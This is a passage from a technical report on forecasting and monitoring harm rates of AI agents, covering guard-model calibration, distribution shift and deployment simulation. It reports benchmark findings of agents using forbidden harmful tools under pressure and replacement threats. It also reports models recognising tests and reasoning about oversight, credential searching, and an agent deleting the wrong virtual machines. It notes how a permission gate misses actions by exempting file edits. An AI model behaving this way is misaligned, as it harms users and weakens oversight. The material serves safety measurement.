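Two well-known methods estimate the new base rate from unlabelled data. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) starts with a guess at the base rate, corrects every score to fit it, and uses the average corrected probability as the next guess, repeating until the average stops changing. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) needs only the classifier's verdicts, not its scores. It measures the classifier's error rates on labelled data, then solves for the base rate that would produce the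 share of flags seen in the new data. For a yes/no flag, this is the Rogan-Gladen correction. If the scores take only two values, the 2002 method gives the same answer, except that it returns zero where the correction would be negative.

Neither method works for the guard model in the running example, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. In a batch of a million actions with 100 harms, it flags about 10,089 actions. If the number of harms doubles, it flags about 10,178, an increase of 0.9%. The count varies by about 100 by chance, so the doubling can't be distinguished from chance variation. Even at the original base rate, almost one batch in five would contain fewer than 10,000 flags, and the base rate estimated from such a batch would be zero or negative.

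Unlabelled actions are easy to collect, so a team could reduce this noise by waiting for more of them. About 8 million would give it an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the base rate. But the calculation assumes that the false-positive rate is still exactly 1%. As with the grader earlier, one extra false alarm per 10,000 actions would roughly double the estimate, and that could happen if users start running slightly more commands that look alarming but are harmless. Collecting more actions wouldn't reveal this error. The estimate is reliable only if the false-positive rate, which is 100 times the base rate, stays constant to within a fraction of a percent of its own value, and no team can count on that.

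Using the full range of scores helps only if harmful actions make up a good share of the actions with the highest scores. Suppose a stricter threshold catches 30 of the 100 harms and flags only 10 harmless actions in a million. If the number of harms doubled, the number of flags would rise from 40 to 70, a much larger increase than chance would be likely to produce.

Without such a threshold, the team should label some of the flags. If the base rate doubled, 1,000 randomly chosen flags would contain about 18 harms instead of 9. Seeing the same difference among randomly chosen actions would take about 91,000 labels. This method still assumes the sensitivity hasn't changed, but it no longer counts extra false alarms as harm.

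### Weighting by task mix

When the task mix changes, the team can recalculate the base rate by weighting the harm rate that the test found for each type of task by that type's new share of real use. Suppose a test of a million actions found 100 harms, and the mix then changed as follows:

| Type of task | Share of test | Share of real use | Harms per 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 90% | 70% | 2 |
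| Managing repositories | 8% | 20% | 40 |
| Running servers | 2% | 10% | 250 |

The base rate of harm was 1 in 10,000 in the test and is now about 1 in 2,900. No single type of task has become riskier, but the riskier types now make up a larger share of tasks. Weighting the test data to match the new mix loses little precision here, because half of the harms in the test came from servers. After weighting, the 100 harms give about as much precision as 81 unweighted ones.

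The same change in the mix of tasks can make a guard model's forecasts for individual actions less calibrated. If the forecasts are calibrated within each type of task, they need no correction. If they are too high for coding tasks and too low for server tasks, the errors may have cancelled out in the test, but they will stop cancelling out as the share of server tasks grows.

For ordinary chat, changes in the mix of conversations over a few months seem to matter moderately. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its predecessor's time and again on conversations from its own. If the change in conversations had been the only source of error, their worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They warn that this does not show how accurate the forecasts would be if a model suddenly gained new abilities to act, as an agent does when it gets access to a payment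 system.

Weighting can't correct for tasks that the test left out. If 1% of real actions move money and the test contained none, the team has no harm rate to weight for them. Those actions could add between 0 and 1 in 100 to the base rate. If 1 in 100 of them were harmful, they would add 1 in 10,000, as much as the original base rate. The team can say that its estimate covers 99% of use, and keep a person in charge of the remaining 1% until it has labels for those actions.

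A test can also include a type of task but miss some cases within it. For example, "managing repositories" covers both tidying a personal project and rewriting the history of a shared one, and the test may include only the first.

### When the same action becomes harmful

Suppose overwriting a branch's history does serious damage one time in ten in a shared repository and never in a personal one. If 1% of these commands in the test ran in shared repositories, the calibrated forecast of serious damage was 1 in 1,000. If a company then adopts the agent and runs half of these commands in shared repositories, the right forecast is 1 in 20. The command and the guard model's score are the same as before, so the company can't detect the change from unlabelled data.

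This happens whenever the guard model's input leaves out what makes an action harmful. *Same Action, Different Justification* tests pairs of agent runs that end in an identical action, but the steps leading up to it were authorised in only one run. Three commercial models judged each action from only its tool, target and parameters. They could distinguish the two runs when the user's intent was visible, but scored near zero when the authority had been delegated or depended on a chain of earlier steps. In the chain cases, most of their errors were allowing the unauthorised action.

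*SudoBench* has 135 pairs of scenarios. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same prompt, but the agent should obey it in one and refuse it in the other, depending on who is asking or where the instruction comes from. Its premise is that the software running current agents gives them neither piece of information.

The better remedy is therefore to record the missing context and show it to the guard model. Commands in shared and personal repositories then count as different cases, so the problem becomes a change in the mix of tasks, which weighting can handle. Without that context, the team has to label actions from the new setting and refit the conversion from scores to probabilities. With about 20 harmful actions in the new labels, it can correct the overall level of the forecasts but will learn little about whether the low forecasts are too low.

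### How far the probability of harm can move

Trivial changes in the wording of a request can greatly change a small probability of harm. In one case tested by Angell and colleagues, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B had a 2 in 10,000 chance of giving harmful advice when asked for the "best way" to spread xenophobic beliefs, but a 45% chance when asked how to spread them "most potently".

That was the worst of 25 rewordings, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical one. But if users chose among the 25 at random, this wording alone would raise the average to at least 1.8%, 90 times the figure for the original request. A test with one wording per request could be wrong by that much. Weighting by type of task wouldn't help, because all the wordings belong to the same type. The evidence comes from single replies by small models, and nobody has shown that agents' actions are equally sensitive to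 wording.

For agents, the closest evidence is from *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025). It gave agents simulated tasks with a safe tool and a forbidden, harmful one. The instructions stated the damage the harmful tool would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and an agent that kept avoiding the harmful tool received up to 12 messages of increasing pressure, such as tighter deadlines or threats to replace it. A run counted as harmful if the agent used the harmful tool at any point.

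| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, and an innocuous name for the harmful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Part of the rise under pressure comes from giving the agent more chances to do harm. The run without pressure covers one round of up to 12 turns, and a full run covers 13 such rounds. If o3 had a constant 2.2% risk in every round, up to 25% of full runs would be harmful, so its observed rate of 10.5% is not evidence that pressure made it more dangerous in any given round. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, a constant risk would make at most 39% of full runs harmful, about half the observed rate. Pressure, or the repeated failure of the safe tool, must have made that model more likely to do harm in a given round.

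The effect of a tool's name is easier to isolate, because the pressure and the number of rounds were the same for both names. In *Crumbling Under Pressure*, Sehwag and Siegel (2025) found that o3 used harmful tools almost four times as often when they had harmless-sounding names, such as "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data", even though the tools' functions and the warnings about them stayed the same. Asking the models about the rules would not have predicted this, since more than 99% of the time they said that the harmful tool was off limits.

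These percentages can't be used as base rates, because in real use the safe option usually works and agents rarely face a dozen escalating threats. The comparison between models is more useful. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would look equally safe in a test without pressure, but under pressure one did harm six times as often as the other. A team therefore can't correct the results of no-pressure tests with a single factor for all models.

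Rates in real use also change, though less dramatically. Williams and colleagues found hateful content in 11.4 of every 100,000 ChatGPT replies from GPT-5. For the next three models they studied, the rates were 38.0, 17.8 and 39.0. The largest change in any category was an 18-fold rise in extremist content between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. However, the starting rate of 0.1 per 100,000 amounts to less than one reply in a sample of about 200,000 conversations, so the true increase could be much smaller.

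### An independent stress test of Claude Code

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., April 2026) reported that Claude Code's auto mode let through 81% of dangerous actions, while Anthropic's own figure on real cases was 17%. The gap illustrates distribution shift, but some of it comes from how the study defined and counted dangerous actions.

Ji and colleagues wrote 128 requests to delete branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs or restart services. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they might affect and whether they concerned a live system. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried them out in sealed containers with imitation command-line tools. A fixed rule used the ticket number, owner and environment to determine which items the user had authorised. An action counted as dangerous if it touched anything else.

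This definition has no severity cut-off, so cancelling a colleague's minor test job counts as much as deleting live data. Many of the actions labelled dangerous would therefore not meet a definition of harm that requires a severity of 7 or more. Claude Opus applied the definition to 253 actions, and a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. Ji and colleagues report that changing the six disputed labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But if people would dispute the same share of all the labels (12%), about 30 are in doubt, and the study did not test the effect of changing that many.

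The guard model never checked 51 of the 115 missed actions because they were file edits inside the project folder, which Claude Code exempts from checks. In the test, a file in that folder stood in for the live system, and the agent edited it when it couldn't find the usual command. Some real projects keep live settings in such files, but in many others the edit would have changed nothing outside the folder. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports that the exemption still existed in October 2026. The miss rate among actions the guard model checked was 70%, which is the fairer figure for comparing guard models.

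The false alarms matter as much as the misses:

| Task | Dangerous actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

Auto mode blocked 19% of the dangerous actions and 20% of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1. The ratio was about 208 on Anthropic's figures. With a ratio of 1, a flag doesn't change the probability of harm. Prior correction can't fix this because it adjusts only the base rate, not the likelihood ratio.

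The overall ratio also depends on the task mix. For cancelling jobs, auto mode blocked dangerous actions 4.5 times as often as safe ones, so a flag was still informative. Deleting stored files made up 59% of the dangerous actions and had the highest miss rate, 93%. If the dangerous actions had been split evenly across the four tasks, the overall miss rate would have been about 75% instead of 81%. Some of these counts are very small, and the agent sometimes retried blocked restarts one by one, which inflated the number of false alarms.

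Ji and colleagues chose requests that place permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they say their results don't contradict Anthropic's. To estimate its own miss rate, a team needs to know what share of its harmful actions resemble the ones in these requests. Nobody has published that share, but if it were a fifth, and the rest resembled Anthropic's real cases, the guard model would miss about 28% of the harmful actions it checks.

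### When models recognise tests

A test may also give the wrong rate because the model can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete transcripts of its own runs in separate sessions and classify each as real use or an evaluation. Across six groups of traditional evaluations, it classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

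The difference between tests and real use is a problem even if models never react to being tested, because weighting test results by task mix works only if the tests include cases like those in real use. The detector classifies about 95% of real conversations as not looking like tests, and it classifies almost no tests that way.

The result does not show that the model noticed the test while it was working, or that noticing changed its behaviour. The detector was given the whole transcript and asked directly whether it came from a test. Williams and colleagues also searched the reasoning the model wrote during 15 tests for scheming, and found explicit statements that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of runs. Nearly all of these came from one test, about sabotaging safety evaluations. Eight of the other tests had none, although the detector had recognised almost every run in them as a test.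 However, a model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so.

How wrong a measured rate might be depends heavily on which of these measures is used. Suppose that a model never does harm when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. The true rate is 1.4 times the measured rate if the model recognises 26.8% of test runs, and about 90 times if it recognises 98.9%. The measured rate could also be too high, if a model takes more risks in a setting it believes is artificial.

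Williams and colleagues found that the model reasoned about how someone would oversee or grade it in 62% of runs in scheming tests, 76% of runs in tests for cheating on tasks, and 0.12% of real conversations. A second model read the reasoning and the actions, and rated how much this reasoning influenced the model's decisions. The average ratings out of 100 were 51 for the scheming tests, 73 for the cheating tests, and 0.08 for real conversations. These ratings are some evidence that this reasoning affects behaviour, but they are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. To measure the effect, someone would have to remove the signs of a test from the same task and compare how often the model does harm with and without them.

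PropensityBench comes closer to such an experiment. One of its six kinds of pressure was a series of messages saying that oversight was weakening and misuse was less likely to be detected, and these messages also made harmful choices more common. But the extra rounds and the failing safe tool affect this result too, and the setting was artificial.

### Signs that an estimate is out of date

A team should check its forecast again whenever there is a new version of the agent or the guard model, a new tool, different standing instructions, or a new group of users. Harms accumulate too slowly for the team to wait for them to show that the forecast is wrong.

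The share of actions that the guard model flags is the easiest figure to watch. In the running example, the model is expected to flag about 10,089 of every million actions, so a count outside roughly 9,900 to 10,300 suggests that something has changed. The count alone doesn't show whether harm has become more common or users are doing more things that trigger false alarms. If the share of checked flags that turn out to be harmful actions has also changed, the probability attached to a flag is out of date.

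The team can also train a simple classifier to distinguish the test actions from last week's actions. If it succeeds, the features it relies on show what is new, such as an unfamiliar tool or much longer tasks. If a growing share of actions comes from types of task that the test barely covered, that is a warning even when the flag rate is steady.

Harmful actions among those the guard model rated safest are more serious evidence of miscalibration. If users report more of them than the forecasts imply, the true excess is probably even larger, because users won't report every harm.

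Forecasts of harm can fail while every metric that doesn't require labels stays normal. If a company connects a test database to its live system, the agent may run the same commands and get the same scores, but each mistake now destroys real data. The team can discover this only by checking what recent actions did, so it needs to keep labelling a random sample of allowed actions even when nothing seems to have changed.

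## Forecasting harm rates before release and checking them afterwards

A developer can avoid many differences between tests and real use by building the tests from real conversations. Before releasing a new model, it can take recent conversations with the old one, have the new model write the next reply, and count how often the new model misbehaves. The result is a forecast that the developer can check a few weeks after release. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues tested it on models in the GPT-5 series.

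### How deployment simulation works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of tracked categories.
4. Grade every reply with fixed instructions for each category, and record the share flagged as the forecast.
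5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

Using the same graders for the forecast and the later check makes the comparison fair, but both rates include the graders' false flags. If a grader wrongly flags 20 replies in 100,000, a forecast of 21 per 100,000 looks close to an observed rate of 25. Subtracting the false flags leaves 1 and 5, so the true rate is five times what the simulation implied.

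The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It tracked 20 categories. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, and the rest were mostly dishonest behaviour, such as lying about tools. The study excluded business accounts, the API, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, so its main results provide little evidence about agents. The simulation regenerates only one reply, although early experiments with several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

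### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared 60 forecasts with real rates, 20 for each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median multiplicative error was 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times larger.

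The correlation arises mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's real rates.

Forecasting changes is harder, but the simulation did better at it than Challenging Prompts, the adversarial set. Both methods covered nine categories of disallowed content over three releases, and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of those 27 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13, and the adversarial prompts in 7. Three of the adversarial prompts' six errors were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the adversarial prompts in 7.

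A developer doesn't know before release which rates will change, so it matters more how often a method gets the direction right when it predicts a large change. In the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10. The adversarial prompts predicted a change that large in 17 cases and got the direction right in 13. By this measure the simulation's lead is small, at 83% against 76%.

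The harder baseline to beat was the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66), partly because of how the logarithmic score weights common misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But this comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong by at least that factor in those categories. The simulation was closer in only three of the nine categories where the rate changed less.

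The largest error was the 21-fold underestimate of calculator hacking. In about 200,000 simulated replies, the forecast rate would have produced about three cases and the real rate about 70, a gap too large to be due to chance. The audit would have discovered this misbehaviour, but a method that can discover a new misbehaviour may still badly misjudge its rate in a later model.

### Turning adversarial results into rates

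To turn failure rates on the adversarial prompts into forecasts, Williams and colleagues used the line mentioned earlier, fitted for each category to three previous models:

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on adversarial prompts) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's failure rate into the formula. The figures for disallowed sexual content show how fragile this is:

| Model | Failures on adversarial prompts | Real rate per 100,000 replies |
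|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.6% | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9% | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 110.2 (forecast: 53.9) |

Among the first three models, those that failed more often on the test failed less often in real use. The fitted α is therefore about −0.96, and the line predicts a lower rate in real use for a model that does worse on the test. GPT-5.4 did worse on the test than GPT-5.2, so the forecast fell to 53.9, about half the real rate. The raw test results had correctly indicated that the rate would rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

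A line has two free parameters, so fitting one to data from three models gives almost no evidence about whether the relationship holds. Beating this baseline shows that adversarial results are hard to convert into rates, but it is weaker evidence that the simulation's own rates are accurate.

### Changes to the registered analysis

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and tests publicly, then revised the forecasts once and corrected the analysis afterwards. The table gives the p-value at each stage for the claim that the simulation beats each baseline:

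| Stage | Against previous rates | Against adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after improvements to the simulation | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The test takes the difference in score for each category and recalculates the average difference with every possible combination of plus and minus signs. The p-value is the share of combinations that favour the simulation at least as much as the real data do. Nine categories have 512 combinations. In the final comparison with adversarial prompts, 24 of them favoured the simulation at least that much, so the p-value was 0.047.

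The team filed the April forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but a day before any member looked at the real rates, so knowledge of the outcomes could not have influenced the forecasts. But anyone deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts, which did not beat either baseline at the usual 5% significance level.

The team made the last two corrections after seeing the outcomes. One fixed the mistyped baseline for fabricated facts, and the other fixed a programming error that had made the adversarial baseline too weak. Both made the simulation look worse, so there is no sign the team chose them to help its case. The team nevertheless says its final result against adversarial prompts should not count as confirmation.

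### Separating the two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people's conversations have changed since the sample. A third measurement separates the two. After release, the developer runs the new model again on conversations from its own period, which gives

forecast / real rate = (forecast / rerun) × (rerun / real rate)

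The forecast and the rerun use the same model and environment, so the first factor measures the effect of changes in the conversations. The rerun and the real rate come from the same period, so the second factor measures the effect of the environment. The two factors can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other is below 1.

Changes in the conversations never accounted for more than the factor of about 2.5 mentioned earlier, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error in the calculator hacking forecast. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT users, a difference they have since corrected. They also took conversations from a long period and later concluded that the most recent ones might have worked better.

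A developer can measure the environment's effect before release by simulating the old model, whose real rates it already knows. In the published rates for harassment, the simulation gave GPT-5.2 37.6 per 100,000 when its real rate was 56.0. It gave GPT-5.4 36.5. If the same bias affects both models, a better forecast is

previous real rate × (simulated rate of new model / simulated rate of old model)

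or 56.0 × 36.5 / 37.6 = 54.4. The real rate was 63.4, so this reduces the error from a factor of 1.74 to 1.17. The benefit is smaller across the nine categories with published figures, where the typical error falls from 1.48 to 1.39. Some categories get worse, because the simulated rate of the old model adds noise of its own.

OpenAI has adopted part of this approach. Its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety tests, compares simulations of the new and old models and predicts, for example, about 30% fewer replies that misrepresent completed work. It also reports that simulated and real rates for GPT-5.5 still differed by a median factor of 1.5, and that chance does not explain all the differences. The card uses a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of categories, so about two out of every 20 unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

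OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it had changed the simulation so much by July that it could not check them fairly. A developer that wants to learn from its forecasts should keep a working copy of the old graders and sampling software until it has measured the real rates.

### Simulating an agent's tools

Regenerating an agent's actions is harder than regenerating a chat reply. The agent may read files that have since changed or call services that no longer return the same results. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

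Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model, the tool simulator, make up the tools' responses. They tested it on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees. The simulator had four sources of information:

- the original run, including any failures of its tools
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands
- a database of past commands and responses
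- read-only access to network services

In a test of realism, a judge model saw the real ending of a run and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would produce this mistake 50% of the time.

That result shows that most simulated runs look real, but rare runs matter more here. A simulator whose runs were recognizably fake 1% of the time and perfect otherwise would also score 49.5%. One percent is 100 times a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so the unrealistic runs could include every run in which the agent might do serious harm. There is some reason to worry about this, because the original run is least helpful when the new model departs from it, and a harmful action may be such a departure.

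A more direct check is to simulate a model on its own runs and compare the simulated and real rates of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI describes these rates as just about within the margin of error. In later tests, where the judge was GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, simulated runs passed as real about 42% of the time. The simulator may have become less convincing, or the newer judge may be better at spotting simulated runs.

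### Forecasts for OpenAI's coding agents

In its system cards, OpenAI applies the method to its own employees' use of coding agents. A language model acting as a monitor reads each simulated run and rates the severity of any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan.

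OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a level 3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Equal rates this low are weak evidence that two models are equally safe. At this rate, 120,000 runs of each model would produce about 12 flags per model, too few to rule out that one is twice as dangerous as the other.

OpenAI also tested the monitor. On 21 real runs that people had put at level 3, it gave the right level or higher 97.6% of the time, and on 63 borderline cases it did so 69% of the time. To see how it would handle unfamiliar misbehaviour, OpenAI removed the description of each category in turn from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of level 3 cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3. At the time, people mainly reviewed runs at levels 3 and 4, so they might not have seen most cases of a new kind of severe misbehaviour, and a forecast based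 on level 3 flags would leave out those cases too.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation forecast more level 3 actions than for GPT-5.5. In one real case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them, so it deleted the contents of three others, and later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost. When OpenAI monitored employees' actual use of the model, it saw increases similar in size to the forecast. This match is the best evidence so far that the method can predict a change in severe misbehaviour by agents. However, some simulated runs started from employees' sessions with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was not a pure forecast.

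The forecast for the next model was a decrease instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports simulations of 54,218 tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (about 1 in 1,600) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (about 1 in 740). If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for this 53% reduction is about 30% to 69%. Astra more often showed awareness of being tested, but the reduction was still about 57% in tasks where neither model did. Despite its lower total, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

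Rates from different cards aren't directly comparable. Between measuring GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI changed the severity scale and expanded the monitor's categories from 6 to 11, so the difference in severe misbehaviour, 0.01% against 0.135%, can't be read as a 13-fold rise. Only comparisons within one card use the same tasks and the same monitor for both models. OpenAI also warns that its employees use the models differently from its customers, so none of these figures is a base rate for the public.

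### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't see a company's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its contributors got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for agreeing to publication. Williams and colleagues had each of three models write a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would score 50%.

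*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough for an outsider with no other information to tell a rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000.

The method's errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most relevant to agents, which include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, than in the other categories. This is unsurprising, since two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages and few resembled agent work. Grading without the model's private reasoning, as an outsider would have to, raised the mean error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0.

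Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This suggests that WildChat conversations can be used to rank models from different companies, but it doesn't show whether the estimated rates are accurate, because the companies' real rates are private.

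It is also unclear how much the ranking reflects severe misbehaviour. A model that misbehaved severely in 1 reply in 10,000 would do so about once in this test, so common faults must largely determine the ranking. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that common faults may also largely determine Petri's overall scores. An outsider could use WildChat to find a model that is unusually careless in conversation, but would need a public collection of agent runs to forecast harmful actions.

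### Failures too rare to simulate

Deployment simulation is a form of random sampling, so the limits on small counts described earlier apply. In 200,000 conversations, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 appears about 20 times, and one with a rate of 1 in 100,000 appears about twice. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at 1 in 200,000 messages, the rate at which one case is expected.

A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 30 million simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and weighting the results to correct for it, as in importance sampling. That would not help with failures that depend on a new ability, because the recorded conversations were with a model that lacked it.

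## Setting thresholds and updating estimates in use

After release, a team uses its forecasts to decide which actions may run. It needs a threshold above which the guard model stops an action, and it has to keep the forecasts accurate even though nobody sees what a stopped action would have done.

### The threshold for one action

Suppose stopping a harmless action costs c and letting a harmful one run costs L. If the probability of harm is p, running the action costs pL on average and stopping it costs (1 − p)c. Stopping is cheaper when

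p > c / (c + L)

If a needless interruption costs $1 and a harm costs $50,000, the threshold is about 1 in 50,000. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives almost the same rule for an agent that decides when to ask a person.

The base rate of 1 in 10,000 is above this threshold, so without a guard model, interrupting every action would minimize expected loss. With the guard model in the running example, it is worthwhile to let most actions run, because an unflagged action has a risk of only 1 in 99,000.

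The formula assumes that stopping an action prevents the harm. If users approve half of the harmful actions they are asked about, an interruption averts only half the loss, and the threshold doubles to 1 in 25,000. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested what an alarm can achieve in simulated robots by restoring them to earlier moments of failed runs. In one group of 66 failures, only 14 contained a moment from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding by carrying on. Adding a scripted recovery move raised the number to 34.

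### What a tenfold error costs

A calibration error matters only if it moves a forecast across the threshold. For example, a flagged action with a forecast risk of 1 in 112 is still worth stopping if its true risk is 1 in 1,120, because both are above the threshold.

Suppose a team lets 900,000 actions run because it forecasts a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, but the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The 90 harms cost $4.5 million at $50,000 each, while interrupting every action would have cost $0.9 million at $1 each, so the error costs $3.6 million. If the forecast is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the team spends $0.9 million on interruptions to avert nine harms that would have cost $0.45 million, so the error costs $0.45 million. The underestimate is eight times as expensive as the overestimate. The assumed cost of a harm is often a guess, and a tenfold error in it shifts the decision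 as much as a tenfold error in the forecast.

Small errors near the threshold cost little. The lowest group in the earlier reliability diagram had a forecast of 1 in 100,000 and a true rate of about 1 in 45,000. Letting those actions run was the wrong decision, but it cost only about $0.1 million more than interrupting them all.

Agents that judge their own reliability may make larger errors. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on decisions such as loan approvals, and the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 comparisons. On average, GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high.

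### When only the ranking matters

If reviewers have time for only 1,000 of a million actions, they should check the 1,000 with the highest forecasts. Multiplying every forecast by ten would not change the selection. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) studies a similar limit, in which an agent may interrupt its user only a fixed number of times.

Calibration matters when harms differ in cost, because the team should then rank actions by expected loss, which is the probability of harm times its cost. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10,000 is an expected loss of $10, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $50. If the guard model understates its lowest probabilities tenfold, the second action's expected loss appears to be $5, and the team ranks it below the first.

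The team also needs calibrated forecasts to decide how many reviewers to hire. If the last action the reviewers have time to check has a 1 in 112 chance of causing $50,000 in harm, checking one more like it would prevent about $446 in losses on average.

### Risk over a whole task

For a task whose actions carry different risks, the earlier formula for at least one harm multiplies the chances that each action is harmless:

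P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is exact if each p is the probability of harm given that no earlier action was harmful. It is wrong if each p is estimated without considering the rest of the task and the failures share a cause.

Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 1 of 1,000 tasks, and each of its 100 actions in a misread task has a 10% chance of harm. Averaged over all tasks, each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. The chance of at least one harm per task is 0.1%, not the 1% found by multiplying that average by 100, because the harms all fall in the misread tasks. After one harmful action, the next has a 10% chance of being harmful too, so the team should stop the whole task.

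When harm requires several safeguards to fail, multiplying their failure rates underestimates the risk if the same cause can make them fail together. Suppose an agent proposes a harmful command in 1 of 100 tasks and the guard model misses 1 in 100 harmful commands. Multiplying these rates suggests that a harmful command gets through in 1 of 10,000 tasks. But if half of the harmful commands come from ambiguous requests that also mislead the guard model, the rate is at least 1 in 200. In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one agent continue another's work in the same workspace. Both agents broke the rules in the same run four times as often as the product of their separate rates implied.

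If the team doesn't know how failures depend on each other, the sum of the probabilities is a safe upper bound on the chance of at least one harm. For 100 actions at 1 in 100,000 each, that bound is 1 in 1,000. Each action passes the threshold on its own, but if the true risk is close to the bound, it would be well worth asking one question that costs $1 and could settle the whole task.

### Conformal risk control

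A team can also set a limit on the average rate of harm and use labelled data to find a threshold that respects it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced a method that works even if the guard model's scores are badly calibrated. For a 0-or-1 loss, the team takes n labelled cases and chooses the highest threshold for which

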